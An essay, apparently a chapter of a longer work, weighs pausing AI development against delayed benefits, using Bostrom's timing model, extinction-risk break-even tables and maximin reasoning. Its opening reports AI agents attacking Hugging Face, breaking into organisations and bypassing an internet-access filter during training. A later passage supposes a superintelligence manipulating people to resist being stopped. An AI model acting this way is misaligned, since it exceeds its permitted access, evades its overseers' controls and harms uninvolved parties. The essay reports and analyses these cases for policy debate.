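After OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the pause lasted two weeks and covered work to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, halted its external hacking evaluations. It also paused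 its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI stopped much more in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

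Neither company seems to have published what this cost. OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $40 billion a year in August, according to The Business Times, so two weeks without revenue would have cost it about $1.5 billion. The August pause must have cost far less than that, since OpenAI stopped training models but kept selling them. Shelving a finished model could cost more. Bostrom thinks the leading companies are only a few months apart, which limits how long any of them can pause alone without falling behind.

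The benefit is just as hard to measure. An agent got past OpenAI's controls again within a month of the two-week pause in August, so the pause didn't solve the problem, but it may have made the next incident smaller.

### Lives lost by waiting and lives saved by it

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose AI will one day prevent some share of these deaths, and a pause delays that day by a year. However long the cures take to develop, another year's worth of people will die before they arrive. If AI would have prevented every death, the pause would lead to 62 million more deaths.

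A pause that lowers the probability of extinction by d saves d × 8 billion lives in expectation. That equals 62 million lives when d is 62 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.78 percentage points.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Break-even reduction in extinction risk | As a share of a 5% risk | As a share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 0.78 points | 16% | 78% |
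| Half | 31 million | 0.39 points | 8% | 39% |
| A tenth | 6.2 million | 0.08 points | 1.6% | 8% |

If the risk is 5% and a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, a year's pause would be expected to save more lives than it loses if AI would prevent half of all deaths, but not if AI would prevent all of them. If the risk is only 0.1%, even a year's pause that removed all of it would be worthwhile only if AI would prevent less than about an eighth of deaths. A two-week pause that delayed everything by two weeks would need to reduce the risk by at most 0.03 percentage points to break even. OpenAI's pause probably delayed medicine by much less than two weeks, because its competitors could keep working.

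The table counts all deaths equally. Someone AI saves from a heart attack at 75 might gain ten years of life, whereas extinction would take about 40 from the average person. Counting years of life instead of lives would therefore cut the break-even points to a quarter of those in the table, unless AI also ended ageing.

Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might have removed. McAleese argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined. If those other risks totalled 0.1 percentage points a year and AI would have ended them, the highest break-even point would rise from 0.78 to 0.88.

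Counting future people has a much larger effect. If 10¹⁶ of them depend on our survival, a year's delay is worth 62 million lives if it lowers the probability of extinction by just one in 160 million. Bostrom counts only people already alive in his 2026 paper, but he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best for future generations if they reduce existential risk.

### Bostrom's operation

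Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. The patient might die on the operating table, but without the operation he will certainly die of the disease.

He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, it will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it immediately raises life expectancy when:

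(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. It falls to 33% if AI would add only 20 years to people's lives. Even with the full 1,400 years, it falls to about 44% if people give each future year 3% less weight than the one before.

The 97% also applies only to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. When people can wait, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model is:

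t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk if they build it today, and r is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. The yearly death rates before and after superintelligence are m₀ and m₁. If the figure in square brackets is 1 or less, they should not wait. Waiting also helps little if safety work achieves almost nothing. If safety work is extremely fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits come when safety work proceeds at an intermediate speed.

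Bostrom's choice of m₀, the annual death rate, overstates the harm of waiting. He sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%, because that gives people an average of 40 more years of life. Among eight billion people, that rate implies 200 million deaths in the first year, while his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. Most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are decades away, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model assumes. The table compares the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with the results of the same formula at the present death rate of 0.78%.

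| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Best wait, as published | Best wait at the present death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A tenth | None | None |
| 5% | Half | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | Half | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |

The 11-year figure is somewhat too high because death rates rise as people age during the wait, but the corrected figure would still be far more than eight months.

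The correction matters less in the version of the model that Bostrom considers more realistic. He expects safety work to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. He guesses that there will be weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, before the work slows. A pause at that stage does the most good, and much of the benefit comes early whatever the death rate. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to pause before using it fully.

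A delay would harm some people more than others. In a rich country, roughly one in 20 people aged 80 will die within a year, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 aged 20. If AI could prevent all these deaths, an 80-year-old should accept a year's delay for her own sake only if it lowers the risk from AI by about five percentage points, while for a 20-year-old less than a tenth of a point is enough. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off favours building superintelligence sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But many old people also care about what happens to their grandchildren.

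Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he posted it online with a warning that it omits other important factors.

### Whether a pause would end

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, claimed in November 2026 that regulating AI too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little. The natural argument is that too little regulation is worse because extinction can't be undone, while governments can repeal a bad law. The reply that month was that a pause could become permanent, depriving people of the benefits of AI.

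On Bostrom's figures, if a pause became permanent and superintelligence never came, people now alive would live 40 more years instead of 1,400. They would lose 97% of what they would lose by dying at once. To be worthwhile for them, a pause with a 1% chance of becoming permanent therefore has to lower the probability of extinction by nearly a full percentage point. If a treaty imposing such a pause cut a 5% risk by a tenth, it would lower it by only half a point, so it would not be worth signing. But if superintelligence would add just 20 years to people's lives, a permanent pause would be a third as bad for them as extinction. The treaty would then have to lower the risk by only a third of a point, so it would be worth signing.

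Anyone who cares about later generations has more reason to agree with Grace, because people who never build superintelligence can still have descendants, and those descendants can decide to build it.

Many countries banned human cloning decades ago and have kept their bans. But when biologists paused some kinds of genetic engineering in 1974 because they feared creating dangerous microbes, they agreed the following year to resume the work under safety rules. AI is more like genetic engineering, since many companies and patients would press for an end to the pause. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. A pause by one leading company ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

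In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects governments to regulate AI too heavily, as he thinks they usually do with technology, so he hesitates to push for more regulation. This doesn't contradict Grace, because he is talking about how likely each mistake is, not how harmful it would be, which is her subject. If too much regulation were nine times as likely as too little, but too little would do 20 times as much harm, leaning towards more regulation would still make sense.

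A commenter on *Holly Elmore's Shortform* who puts the risk from misaligned AI at about 5% raises a more serious objection, that heavy regulation might barely affect that risk while making permanent totalitarian rule more likely. The added risk of totalitarian rule belongs in C, and it could outweigh a small d. Bostrom also fears that the inspectors a worldwide ban would need could make such rule more likely. He worries too that a ban with an exception for national security would move AI work into the military, and that computer chips would keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended.

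People who agree that a pause might help also disagree about when to start. Bostrom warns that if one comes too early, the public may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it is needed. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues instead that pausing now would make later pauses much more likely, and adds that nobody can stop AI development at a moment's notice. OpenAI's record gives this view some support, since the company paused in August and then much more broadly in September. But that is one company responding to a new incident, and voters asked to give up economic growth may be less patient.

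A badly designed law could delay AI's benefits without reducing the risk. The AI entrepreneur Oren Etzioni, interviewed by Schlott in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, supports regulating AI but is "terrified" of politicians doing it out of fear. Grace was less worried about this in an earlier essay. According to Matuschak's summary in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she responds to the objection that officials don't understand AI well enough to regulate it by arguing that slowing something down doesn't require understanding it. That is probably true, but officials who don't understand AI could just as easily slow down work on safety or medicine.

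### Whether talk of extinction displaces likelier harms

Precaution against one risk can also draw attention away from others. Two writers who have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones raised this concern about AI in a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal. They think AI is creating real dangers, but that the fear of extinction has "diverted time and attention" from the more obvious ways people could misuse it.

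Their best example is a 2025 study in which RAND tried to rule out ways AI might cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world doesn't have enough usable warheads to kill everyone. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people, or even billions, therefore didn't count. Their objection that this is a poor way to set priorities is correct. If AI had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, the expected loss would be ten million lives, compared with eight million for a 0.1% chance of extinction, counting only people now alive.

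They are less convincing about the Hugging Face attack. They point out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards, put the agents in a badly secured environment and set them impossible tasks. They compare such episodes to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to its limits to see what breaks. But these agents also attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test.

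Jerry Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer and AI entrepreneur, goes further in Mounk's interview, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. He considers extinction by AI about as worrying as an alien landing, and calls it "a made-up risk" in contrast to biological warfare. But the two risks overlap, because an engineered plague is one of the main ways people think AI could kill everyone. Work to prevent such a plague would help whether an AI or a terrorist planned to release it.

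#### Testing the argument premise by premise

Even if likelier harms get too little attention, talk of extinction may not be the reason. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the "Distraction Argument" as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus their laws on the future too. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

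They accept that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have a lot of influence, but those in the tobacco and energy industries had it too, and they usually played risks down. Companies still respond to present problems that hurt their image. Google, for example, took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

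Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", though they allow that there could be some distraction. For instance, a regulator worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, which may do nothing to prevent a takeover.

Their evidence is good enough to reject the claim that concern about extinction has crowded out everything else. It is weaker against the claim that present harms would have received more attention without that concern, because attention to both could grow even if one slowed the other. Most of the evidence also dates from 2024 or earlier. Newsom signed a different law on catastrophic risk in 2025, and the public paid far more attention to extinction in 2026. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in 2023, so he isn't neutral on this question, though anyone can check the reasoning.

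Swoboda and colleagues also examine two arguments about which precautions are worth taking. The first is that AI can threaten humanity only through human recklessness or malice, so governments can deal with those and need not spend much on AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues answer that governments could do both, and may need to study takeover scenarios to find out which human failings matter most. The second argument is that people will have many chances to intervene before AI can destroy them. Pinker, for example, wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop a superintelligence once it existed, because it might manipulate them or acquire resources without their help. Intervening earlier is more promising, but that means restricting or halting development, which is the most expensive precaution.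 Anyone reassured by Pinker's answer should therefore want governments to be able to halt development, even if they hope it is never necessary.

### When nobody can trust a probability

So far the costs and benefits have depended on p or d. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate these well enough to guide policy. If they are right, people need another way to decide.

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog that nobody is good at predicting the results of radical technological change. He saw extinction by AI as one distant possibility among many, so he wasn't impressed by arguments for it and thought development should go ahead. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accusing Cowen of reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander wrote that if astronomers saw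 a huge alien spaceship approaching the Earth, nobody could predict what it would do, but that would hardly be a reason to stop worrying.

Alexander is right that ignorance isn't evidence of safety, though it isn't evidence of danger either. Cowen had a better argument that doesn't depend on mistaking ignorance for safety. He thought the long period of relative stability that Americans were used to was ending whatever they did about AI. If so, halting AI wouldn't keep things as they were, and the people who want to halt it can't predict the results of doing so either.

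#### Preparing for the worst

*Maximin* is a rule for deciding without probabilities. A person following it compares the worst possible outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin is a terrible general rule. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. He would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, he should stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash.

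The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that the rule is reasonable in some situations. He took three conditions from John Rawls and added a fourth:

- The decision-makers have no probabilities, or have good reason to distrust the ones they have.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that maximin guarantees them.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
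- They consider only realistic threats.

The New Yorker doesn't meet these conditions, because he knows crashes are very rare and cares a lot about having a better job. Gardiner thought climate change might meet them.

AI catastrophe meets some of these conditions. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the probabilities are unreliable, and hardly anyone would accept extinction. Whether the threat is realistic is more controversial. Kaplan would say it isn't, but the researchers who gave AI catastrophe a median probability of 10% presumably think it is. Someone can judge a threat realistic without putting a number on it, but that is still a rough judgment of probability.

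The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because cures for most diseases are a large gain, especially for people who are already ill. A young, healthy and comfortable person may care little about what AI would add to her life, while her grandmother may care about it more than almost anything else.

#### When every option is dangerous

The *precautionary principle*, in its strong form, requires governments to prevent any activity that might cause serious harm, even without proof that it will. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that bans nuclear power to avoid accidents may end up burning more coal. Testing new drugs for longer protects patients from side effects, but others die while waiting for the drugs.

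The same problem arises with AI. Halting its development could lead to a war over cheating or a permanent tyranny, and as Leben points out, humanity might die out without AI as well as because of it. Maximin therefore favours neither option. People avoid this result by noticing only some of the dangers, and Sunstein thinks this is how the precautionary principle usually appears to give an answer.

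Gardiner's conditions help with this because they exclude far-fetched dangers. If death by a plague that only AI could have prevented is much less realistic than death by AI, maximin again favours a halt. But deciding whether it is less realistic requires another judgment about which disaster is more likely.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein accepts that the maximin rule may make sense when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. He thinks the difficult cases are those where removing a danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains. Both might be true of a halt to AI.

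#### From research to a halt

Gardiner's conditions support the cheaper measures much more clearly than the expensive ones.

| Measure | What people would give up | How it could cause a disaster | Do Gardiner's conditions support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Money and other work | By speeding up dangerous AI | Yes |
| Outside audits | Some weeks, staff time and secrecy | By creating false confidence | Yes |
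| One company delays a release | Revenue and perhaps its lead | By letting a less careful competitor get ahead | Yes for weeks or months, doubtful for years |
| International halt | Growth and medicine for as long as it lasts | By leading to war, tyranny or a permanent ban | Only for people who care little about what AI would bring |

Strict maximin, however, gives no reason to choose the cheaper measures. After any amount of research and auditing, the worst possible outcome is still extinction, as it would be if nobody had done anything. The same is true if one company delays a release. Only an effective halt could rule out extinction by AI, but of all the measures, a halt fits Gardiner's conditions least well.

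Cheap measures can be justified without maximin. Suppose a year of outside audits costs $100 million. At $10 million per American life, the audits are worth paying for if they lower the probability of extinction by more than one in 34 million. An official who has no idea whether the risk is 0.1% or 10% can still be confident that good audits would do that much, though she must also believe that they would do more good than harm.

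She can't judge a halt so easily. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, each year of a halt has to lower the probability of extinction by 0.39 percentage points to make up for the lives lost to delayed medicine. She might believe that a halt would do this, but she would need a reason to think the risk is at least that large to begin with.
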